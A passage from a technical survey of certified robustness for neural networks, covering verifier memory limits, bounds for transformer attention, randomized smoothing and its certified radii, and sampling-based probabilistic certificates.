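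With branch and bound, this saving disappeared because most of the memory held slopes, which the verifier keeps separately for each neuron and each case it is processing. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights take up about 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Peak memory was 1,537 megabytes on one GPU and 1,541 on each of two. A larger image network had 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes, and sharding didn't help there either, although the verifier proved its property without any splitting. Processing many cases together makes branch and bound fast but also uses up the memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. They have not tried this or tested more than two GPUs.

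### Training for verifiability

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. During training they compute bounds like the ones above and penalise a negative worst-case margin, which favours weights that keep the bounds tight. This training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, networks trained this way in the early 2020s for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly, compared with more than 90% for networks trained in the ordinary way.

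### What attention adds

Language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and uses attention heads to pass information between them. To pass information to a token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query for that token, and a key and a value for every token it can draw information from. The score s_j of token j is the scaled dot product of the query and token j's key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, where the weight of token j is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of all the e^(s_l). The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

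In a ReLU network, a verifier only multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, it has to multiply two uncertain numbers, since a perturbation can change both the query and the key. If q lies in [q_L, q_U] and k in [k_L, k_U], then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) can't be negative, and multiplying this out gives

> qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

Two flat planes, from opposite corners of the range of q and k, lie above the curved surface qk and bound it from above. An earlier verifier always used the same one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead take a weighted average of the two and optimise the weight, as α-CROWN does with slopes. For example, if q and k both lie in [−1, 1], the planes are q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1. Each plane alone reaches 3 somewhere in that range, but their equal-weight average is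 1 everywhere, which is the true maximum of qk.

On sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, this raised the largest verified radius by up to 3.6 times, with the greatest gains for the deepest models. It also took 33 to 97 times as long. For example, a six-layer model on one dataset took about 16 minutes per problem. The perturbation changes a single word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ball around an embedding may contain few or no meaningful words.

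### Softmax is the easier half

Each softmax weight depends on all the scores, but *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows that the worst case has a simple exact solution once the verifier has an interval for each score. Suppose the verifier must find the smallest possible weighted average of some fixed values. If the other scores stay the same, raising one score moves the average in only one direction, so the worst case has every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. But the worst case always gives the tokens with the lowest values their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest, so after sorting the values, the verifier has to check only K + 1 cut-off points.

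They added this to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with a single attention layer. The "full blocks" in the table also include the ReLU-type layers that follow attention in a transformer.

| Model and images | ℓ∞ radius | Verified by CROWN | Verified with the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Attention only, digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
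| Attention only, all ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Full block, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Full block, greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The first three rows count only images that the model classified correctly. The last two count all images, of which the models classified 70.8% and 34.6% correctly without perturbation. The large improvements are on the task of telling a 0 from a 1. On ten classes, the method fails to verify most images, even with the softmax solved exactly.

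*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces what remains to the scores and values depending on the same tokens. Interval bounds ignore this, as they ignored the shared x₂ in the example. For a single head, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if each can vary within a box and one is also the query. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head when the scores can move by a moderate amount. If the query stays fixed, the worst case can be computed exactly in a fraction of a second. The same method works when each token can only be replaced from a short list, such as a word's synonyms, even if the query changes too. The difficulty therefore comes from the product of query and key, and only under continuous perturbations.

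Ataei also built a tighter bound that treats the whole head as one problem, and tested it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. With every token perturbed by 1% of its length, the new bound typically exceeded the worst case by about 10% of the range over which the head's output can move, compared with 217% for CROWN and about 1,900% for intervals. The new bound took a median of 22 seconds per head to compute for a context of five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds for five.

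Each of these bounds covers a single attention head. For a complete block, CROWN adds up the worst cases of all the operations, although no single input causes them all. Ataei estimates that, for the non-linear part of a GPT-2 block, this summing alone overstates the worst case by a median factor of 140, and GPT-2 small has twelve blocks.

### Whole language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports certificates for the output of the complete GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers and 124 million parameters. The certificates hold for 40% of 50 inputs, at a radius of 0.002 around the embeddings. This radius is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates do not cover any change of wording.

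The 40% is also not a deterministic result. Zhang and colleagues replace the network by its linear approximation at the input and add an allowance for the error. They have a proven formula for the allowance, but in practice they estimate the error from samples and double it. In a four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven one, so using the formula would make the allowance at least 75 times larger and probably leave few or no certificates. Attacks found no counterexample to the certificates, but the procedure has no stated δ, and in this respect it guarantees less than a PAC certificate does.

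Another option is to verify only the end of the network. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this for toxic-text classifiers they built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each model, recorded the numbers that reached the final layer, and drew boxes around them. The final layer is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so interval arithmetic is exact and takes almost no time. Every set of boxes they tried contained points that the classifier would label harmless. Nobody can turn such a point back into text, though, so it is unknown whether any real toxic message would evade the classifier. Even a successful proof would have covered only texts whose final-layer inputs fall inside a box.

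## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives worst-case certificates without using a network's weights, so it works with networks far too large for deterministic verifiers.

### The smoothed model and its radius

Take a base model f and an image x. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and let f classify the result. Over all possible noise, f returns each class with some probability. The smoothed model g answers with the most probable one:

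> g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + z) = c), where z is the noise

Call that largest probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

> r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. An image that keeps its label on 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5 therefore has a radius of about 1.16. The radius depends on f only through p.

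A longer version of the formula, r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses the runner-up's probability q. The short version assumes that all the remaining probability goes to one other class, so it gives no positive radius when p is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends the longer version when heavy noise scatters the votes. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.10, the longer version still gives a radius of 0.58σ.

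### Why the radius holds

If an attacker moves the image by a distance s, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The certificate uses only the share p of the original cloud that f labels "panda", not which parts of the cloud those are. It must therefore hold for every f with that share, so the proof uses the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves.

This worst case follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma uses the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original cloud's density at each point, which is high on the side the attacker moved towards and low on the other side. The worst f assigns "panda" to the points with the lowest ratio until they make up a share p of the original cloud, because those points hold as little of the moved cloud as possible. For Gaussian noise, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies along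 the direction of the attack, so the worst "panda" region is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attack.

Only the direction of the shift now matters. Along it, the original cloud is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for a share p of the cloud to lie behind it. More than half of the moved cloud lies behind the boundary exactly when its centre does, that is, when s < σΦ⁻¹(p). For any shift shorter than this, even the worst f keeps its majority, so the real network does too.

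Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the network might have exactly that flat boundary. For a network with a different boundary, the certified radius can be far too small. In one version of an extreme case from Cohen and colleagues, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f outputs "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At input 0, 54% of the noisy copies fall outside this interval, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But the interval contains a larger share of the noisy copies at 0 than at any other input, so "yes" is the majority output everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

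The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the theorem as a speed limit on Φ⁻¹(p), which changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however erratic the base model is. The input must therefore move at least σΦ⁻¹(p) before Φ⁻¹(p) reaches 0 and the majority is lost. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz. Some other certified networks have a Lipschitz limit built into their layers, so their users can compute a radius exactly. With smoothing, p has no formula, so the certifier has to estimate it by sampling.

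### The certifying algorithm

Cohen and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies (they used 100,000), count how many get the candidate class, and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p with confidence 1 − δ.
3. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

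The second step needs fresh copies because the bound is valid only for a class chosen beforehand. The class that wins a count has often received more votes in it than its true probability would predict. If the first step picks the wrong class, the bound will nearly always be below one half, and the procedure abstains.

If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree and δ = 0.001, the lower bound on p is about 98.9% and the radius is 2.29σ, slightly less than the 2.33σ for p = 0.99.

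Classifying an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds per image and abstained on 1%.

### The cap on the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p = 1. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is δ^(1/n), and the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(δ^(1/n)). For δ = 0.001:

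| Copies n, all in agreement | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 5.5 × 10^14 | 7.62σ |

The last row gives the number of copies needed to double the radius certified with 100,000 copies. One of the faster pipelines described below, which classifies 825 small images per second, would need about 21,000 years to classify that many. The radius grows slowly because the tail of the bell curve falls off so quickly. Certifying a radius of 7.62σ requires proof that fewer than about one copy in 80 trillion disagrees, and the number of copies tested without a disagreement has to grow in proportion to that rarity.

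Larger radii therefore have to come from larger σ. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports that using 10 to 100 times fewer noisy copies commonly shortens the radius by only about 20%. The confidence sequences in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* needed 531 copies on average to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is robust at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

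*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on very large networks with deterministic certificates, objects that smoothing's false-certificate rate of up to 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more copies. The arithmetic doesn't support the claim about copies. With 100,000 unanimous copies, cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and three times as many copies would restore it. The paper also objects that smoothing requires thousands of network runs per image, which is much harder to answer.

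To avoid repeated runs of the network, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network by a linear function near the image, converts the result into a simple probability distribution over classes, and samples from that distribution. On small devices this ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to votes drawn from the approximation, so the stated confidence carries over to the real network only as far as the approximation is accurate.

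### From noise training to diffusion models

The theorem holds for any base model, but a network trained only on clean images gets tiny certified radii or none. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.5, the noisy copies lie about 194 units from the original, so the network has to recognise images that look nothing like its training data. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) contrasts this distance with the certified radius, which is about 4σ at best, or 2 units here.

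Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images. In 2019 they certified 49% of a sample of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, when no other certified defence worked on ImageNet. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

Training a special classifier for every noise level takes a lot of compute. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by using a separate network to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The two networks together count as the base model f, so the theorem applies unchanged. For a standard ImageNet classifier, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when the denoiser was trained without access to the classifier's internals.

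In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise at many levels. They only had to pick the level that matched σ. They ran the denoiser once per copy instead of in the many small steps used for image generation, because each of those steps adds fresh noise, which can only destroy information about the original. Without retraining, this certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. At radius 3 it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method, which used a specially trained network.

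Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, attribute part of the accuracy loss to the denoiser. Its estimate of the noise is inaccurate, and the error grows with σ, so the classifier receives images slightly different from those it was trained on. They searched for the noise that produced the most misleading denoised images and trained the classifier on those images. They reached 29% certified accuracy at radius 3.

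| Work | Data | Test images | n | σ | Certified at r = 0.5 | Certified at r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.12 to 1.0 | 43% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, classifier retrained | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.25 to 1.0 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.25 to 1.0 | 62.8% | 46.6% |
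| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 to 1.0 | 49% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 to 1.0 | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet | 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74% | 64% |

All rows use δ = 0.001, and each percentage is for the best σ at that radius. Progress from 2019 to 2022 was large. The 2025 ImageNet gain was measured on only 100 images. At radius 0.5, the 2025 result is 74 out of 100, compared with 68 for Carlini and colleagues' method with a retrained classifier, but that result is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 82%. Radius 3 is also close to the cap. With σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, an image gets that radius only if at most three copies disagree.

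These percentages also drop on new photographs. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 and n = 10,000 certified 39.17% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5, but 23.95% of the 2,021 images in CIFAR-10.1, a later set with the same ten classes.

Diffusion models are also slow. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet pipeline has 857 million parameters and takes 1.5 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, or about four hours for 10,000 copies of one photograph. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. It reports 85 times less computation than diffusion-based methods and certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average, with the largest gains at large radii. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian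 Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), diffusion pipelines were still ahead on ImageNet against the older benchmark results, but the paper's own method ran 9 to 12 times faster.

### A certificate for a different model

A smoothing certificate does not apply to the base model on its own, which may even label the unaltered image differently from the smoothed model. NNV3's documentation lists this as a disadvantage compared with conformal methods, which certify the base model directly. Setting σ to 0 would make the two models identical, but the certified radius would also be 0. The documentation also notes that conformal methods give only an average-case guarantee, so a user has to choose between a worst-case certificate for the smoothed model and a weaker one for the base model.

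If f is a binary linear classifier, the smoothed model makes the same predictions as f, and the certified radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so smoothing can change their predictions.

Most users must run the vote in deployment, which takes 100 or more network runs per answer. They can do this for any model they can query, and the same idea extends to text if random word changes replace the Gaussian noise.

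### Accuracy against noise

A larger σ raises the cap on the radius, but it also wipes out detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show both effects:

| σ | Correct without attack | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

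The zeros come from the cap on the certified radius, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. A tester who reports the best entry in each column is combining results from three different classifiers, which cannot all be deployed at once.

Some images tolerate far more noise than others, so it would help to choose σ separately for each image. But the theorem assumes that σ stays the same when an attacker changes the image, and a σ chosen from the image might change too. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by using one smoothed model to choose σ, with its own certified radius, and a second to classify the image at that σ. The classification is stable within the smaller of the two radii. Each certificate gets half of δ, so the total chance of error stays the same.

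Their abstract reports relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over an earlier method that also varies σ. With n = 10,000, their system certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% of the images at those radii, while ordinary diffusion smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. At radius 2, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified no images, their system certified 17.0%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 24.0%. Varying σ therefore gives one classifier that does reasonably well at every radius, though at each radius in this comparison some fixed σ does better. Varying σ also takes about 60% more time per image.

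Many papers summarise this trade-off with the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always outputs "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 images, and its votes are always unanimous. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, its average radius is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases. They also found that training methods that raise the average make the model less robust on hard images.

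### Changes to every pixel

An ℓ2 certificate gives weak protection against attacks that change every pixel slightly. If each of d values moves by u, the ℓ2 distance is u√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius r guarantees a per-pixel radius of only r/√d. For an ImageNet photograph √d is 388, so the radius of 0.5 in the tables allows each value to move by 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. Certifying a change of one full step in every value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. The panda attack has an ℓ2 length of about 2.7.

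Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other noise distributions would work against other kinds of attack. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) largely ruled this out for attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, and groups led by Greg Yang and Avrim Blum reported similar limits that year.

Kumar and colleagues consider a base model that adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise moves the sum by only about σ√d, whatever its distribution, while an attacker who adds u to every value moves it by u·d. A shift of a few times σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to change the majority vote. Since the certificate depends only on the vote, it must hold even for a network that works like this sum. For p = 0.99 in a two-class problem, their bound limits the per-pixel radius to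 7.07σ/√d for any independent noise. Gaussian noise already achieves 2.33σ/√d, so another distribution could improve the radius by at most a factor of about three. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube around the image does much worse, with a limit proportional to 1/d.

The usual reply is that σ can grow with image size. Cohen and colleagues note that people and networks can recognise a large image through more noise than a small one, and they prove a version of this. Suppose a classifier averages every 2 by 2 block of pixels before classifying the image. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the large image can take twice the σ of the small one with the same distribution of votes. Its certified ℓ2 radius therefore doubles. Since √d also doubles, the per-pixel radius stays the same.

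The proof is correct, and it means that higher resolution alone makes per-pixel certificates neither worse nor better, provided σ grows with the image. Carrying a radius of 0.5 from a 32 by 32 image to a 224 by 224 one in this way would require raising σ from 0.25 to 1.75, but the ImageNet experiments above use σ of at most 1.0.

Some researchers have claimed that even the ℓ2 radius shrinks with dimension, but the bound cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not show this for Gaussian noise. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of about p of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension, which adds little to the cap.

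The limits of Kumar and colleagues apply only to certifiers that use just the vote under a single noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists two ways to use more information. The first is to also measure the vote under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base models. The second is to reduce the dimension of the input before adding noise, on the assumption that natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values.

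## Measuring how often random perturbations change the answer

Users who want to keep the original network instead of a smoothed model can use average-case certificates, which can hold even if a small share of perturbations change the answer.

### The failure probability

Take an input x and choose a probability distribution over its perturbation set. A common choice adds an independent random value between −r and r to every pixel. The failure probability is

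> p = the chance that f(x + z) ≠ f(x), where z is a random perturbation from the chosen distribution

The certificate bounds p for one input and one distribution, and p can be very different under another distribution over the same perturbation set.

Most methods work with the margin over the strongest rival class. A perturbation causes a failure when it makes this margin negative.

### Linear bounds on random inputs

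For a worst-case certificate, CROWN takes its linear lower bound on the margin and assumes that every pixel moves in the most harmful direction, which lowers the bound by r times the sum of the sizes of its weights. *PROVEN* keeps the linear function but lets the pixels move independently at random, so that most of their effects cancel. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

> p ≤ exp(−m² / (2r²·‖A‖²))

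where m is the value of the linear function at the unaltered image and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. There is no δ, because the method draws no samples.

To certify ε = 0.0001, m must be at least 4.3·r·‖A‖. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and weights of equal size, the worst-case requirement is 28·r·‖A‖, more than six times as much. The certified radius grows far less. It rose by 34%, from 0.0096 to 0.0129, for a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and by 16% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons.

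Letting half of all perturbations fail raises the digit classifier's radius only to 0.01294, because CROWN's linear function has to lie below the margin on the entire ball. As the ball grows, the function gets lower until it is negative even at the unaltered image, at which point no tolerance helps.

*PROVEN* also covers Gaussian noise, but its guarantee is incomplete there. CROWN's linear function is a valid bound only inside the ball, and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. The experiments allow a standard deviation of up to a third of the radius, which keeps each pixel inside with probability at least 99.7%. If the noise is independent across pixels and has the maximum standard deviation, all 784 pixels stay inside in only 12% of draws. In the other 88%, the linear function may not bound the network's output.

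### Counting failures directly

Anderson and Sojoudi drop the linear function and check the margin on random images from the ball. If the margin is never negative, they certify the radius and try a larger one. Otherwise they try a smaller one. They draw fresh samples for each radius. For the four-layer digit classifier, this gave an average radius of 0.569 at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, which is 44 times the radius *PROVEN* certified at the same ε. The search took about nine minutes on a laptop, compared with about one minute for *PROVEN*.

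A user would get smaller radii than these because the experiments compare the correct class with one randomly chosen wrong class, while a digit classifier has nine wrong classes. Counting a failure whenever any wrong class scores higher than the correct one would need no extra runs, but it would produce more failures. The stated δ applies to a single radius, so a search that tries 20 radii issues a false certificate with probability up to 20δ, which is still only 0.0002 here.

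This method is an instance of the scenario approach, which control engineers use to replace a condition on nearly all random cases with the same condition on a finite sample. When only one number is adjustable, such as the smallest margin, the method amounts to the zero-failure test. In that case, the binomial formula requires 11,508 samples and the scenario formula requires 25,026.

The scenario approach is more useful when several numbers have to be fitted at once. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, fit a region around the network's outputs. If the region has k adjustable parameters and the fitting problem is convex, then

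> N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + k)

samples are enough to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the region contains all but a fraction ε of the outputs. In their example, a tiny network has five inputs and two outputs, and three parameters set the centre and size of an ellipse. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this takes 291 samples. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the example, because they took the ellipse's shape from the same 291 outputs. A separate sample for the shape would close the gap.

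A larger region can sometimes prove safety when the smallest one cannot. Suppose that the outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and that an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. The smallest circle around the triangle has radius 1 and reaches down to −1, so it cannot prove safety. A circle with radius 1.25 and centre (1, 0.75) also contains the triangle but reaches down only to −0.5, so it can. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore choose the region and check its safety in a single optimisation.

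A fixed sample size wastes runs on networks whose failure rate is far from the threshold. PROVERO, a tool that Teodora Baluta and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts the number of runs during the test. The user sets a threshold and a small gap above it, and the tool distinguishes networks with failure rates below the threshold from those with rates above the gap, with confidence 1 − δ. It starts with coarse comparisons that need few runs and makes finer ones only if the coarse ones are inconclusive. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.1%. A network that fails 10% of the time will fail at least five times in 100 runs with probability 98%, while a network exactly at the threshold will do so with probability less than one in ten million. A hundred runs are therefore usually enough to reject the worse network.

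### Estimating very rare failures

If p is one in a billion, it takes about a billion random perturbations to see one failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such probabilities by multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 for simulating particles that rarely get through a barrier. It approaches the failures in stages:

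1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the level, which a random perturbation gets below about a tenth of the time.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, and undo any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the level.
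4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last round multiplies it by the share of the set that has failed. Eight full rounds and a final share of one half give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small collision-detection network with six inputs. Exact verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that it could violate 172. Ten billion ordinary random samples found no violation for 8 of the 172, while splitting found violations for all 172 and took about three seconds per property. On a DenseNet image classifier with about two million parameters, memory limits restricted them to sets of only 300 perturbations, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

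Splitting does not give a PAC bound. An estimate above zero proves that the network can fail, because it comes with a counterexample, but an estimate of zero proves nothing. The program stops and returns zero when the running estimate falls below a preset floor, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. If the surviving samples have gathered in one part of the ball and the failures lie in another, the small steps may never reach the failures. The estimate is then too low by an unknown amount, and no δ bounds the probability of this happening. RoMA, which researchers have since applied to language models, has a similar weakness, because it extrapolates to rare failures from a normal curve fitted to the network's scores.

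### Rotation, blur and colour

Independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of a tilted or shaking camera. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, certify transformations that have a few random parameters, such as a rotation by up to 35° in either direction. They compare the network's class probabilities before and after the transformation. If every class's probability changes by less than half the gap between the top two, the answer stays the same.

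This criterion comes from CC-Cert, a 2021 method by Pautov and colleagues that uses a Chernoff-type inequality to bound the chance of a large change in the class probabilities. The inequality contains an expected value, which CC-Cert has to estimate from samples. The criterion is also slightly too strict. If the top two classes start at 60% and 30%, and a rotation raises the first to 80%, the rotation counts as a failure even though the top class's lead has grown.

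PRoA draws transformed copies of an input until it can decide from the number of failures whether the failure probability p is below the tolerance. It uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows stopping at any time. With a tolerance of 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Zhang and colleagues certified a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, against rotation on 54% of ImageNet photographs, using an average of 5,820 copies and 16 seconds per photograph. They certified a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters on 41%, taking 50 seconds per photograph. In a separate comparison, they certified a failure probability below 5% for 57.8% of photographs, but the paper mistakenly describes this as the share above 5%.

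Hoeffding's inequality again needs more samples than necessary when failures are rare. If no copy fails, PRoA needs about 6,900 copies to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at this δ, while the zero-failure test would need 449 and the betting test about 500.

### Verifying a stand-in

Counting failures does not reveal dangerous directions that the sample missed. Some methods use the same runs to build a simple model of the network's behaviour near x, then analyse that model over the whole ball.

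DeepPAC, which Renjue Li, Pengfei Yang and colleagues published in 2022, fits a linear function to the margin on random perturbations, choosing the weights that minimize the largest error, e. By the scenario approach, the linear function is within e of the true margin for all but a fraction ε of perturbations, with confidence 1 − δ. DeepPAC uses a simple formula to find the linear function's lowest value over the ball, and issues a certificate if that value minus e is positive.

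Fitting a weighted sum to the network's outputs is a stricter test than counting how many random perturbations change the answer. If the network were exactly a weighted sum, the fit would recover its weights, and the formula would give the exact worst case, including the attack direction that random draws hardly ever come near. A real network can still have an adversarial example among the uncovered perturbations, where the fit's error exceeds e.

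Large images are difficult because the number of runs needed grows with the number of weights to fit. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values, so the scenario formula gives about 123 million runs at ε = δ = 0.02. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) likewise estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that DeepPAC would need more than 100 million runs for YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in images.

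Conformal methods instead enclose the outputs in a region. In an earlier paper on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large segmentation network. They used a verifier to compute a guaranteed output region for the small network, then enlarged it by a conformal margin to account for the imitation error. This works if few pixels can change, but when the whole image can be perturbed, the small network becomes too hard to train and the verifier runs out of memory.

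Hashemi and colleagues therefore replaced the small network in 2025 with a construction that needs no verifier:

1. Run the segmentation network on 4,000 random perturbations and compress the outputs to fewer dimensions.
2. Take the convex hull of the resulting points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all.
3. Define the stand-in as the network itself followed by a step that moves its output to the nearest point of the hull. The stand-in's output can then never leave the hull.
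4. Run 8,000 fresh perturbations, measure the gap between the network and the stand-in, and use the second-largest gap score to enlarge the hull.
5. Certify each pixel whose predicted class has the highest score everywhere in the enlarged region.

With 99.7% confidence, the region contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of random perturbations. The guarantee covers all pixels at once. A street scene in the CamVid dataset has 691,200 pixels, so separate certificates with δ = 0.001 for each pixel could include almost 700 false ones on average.

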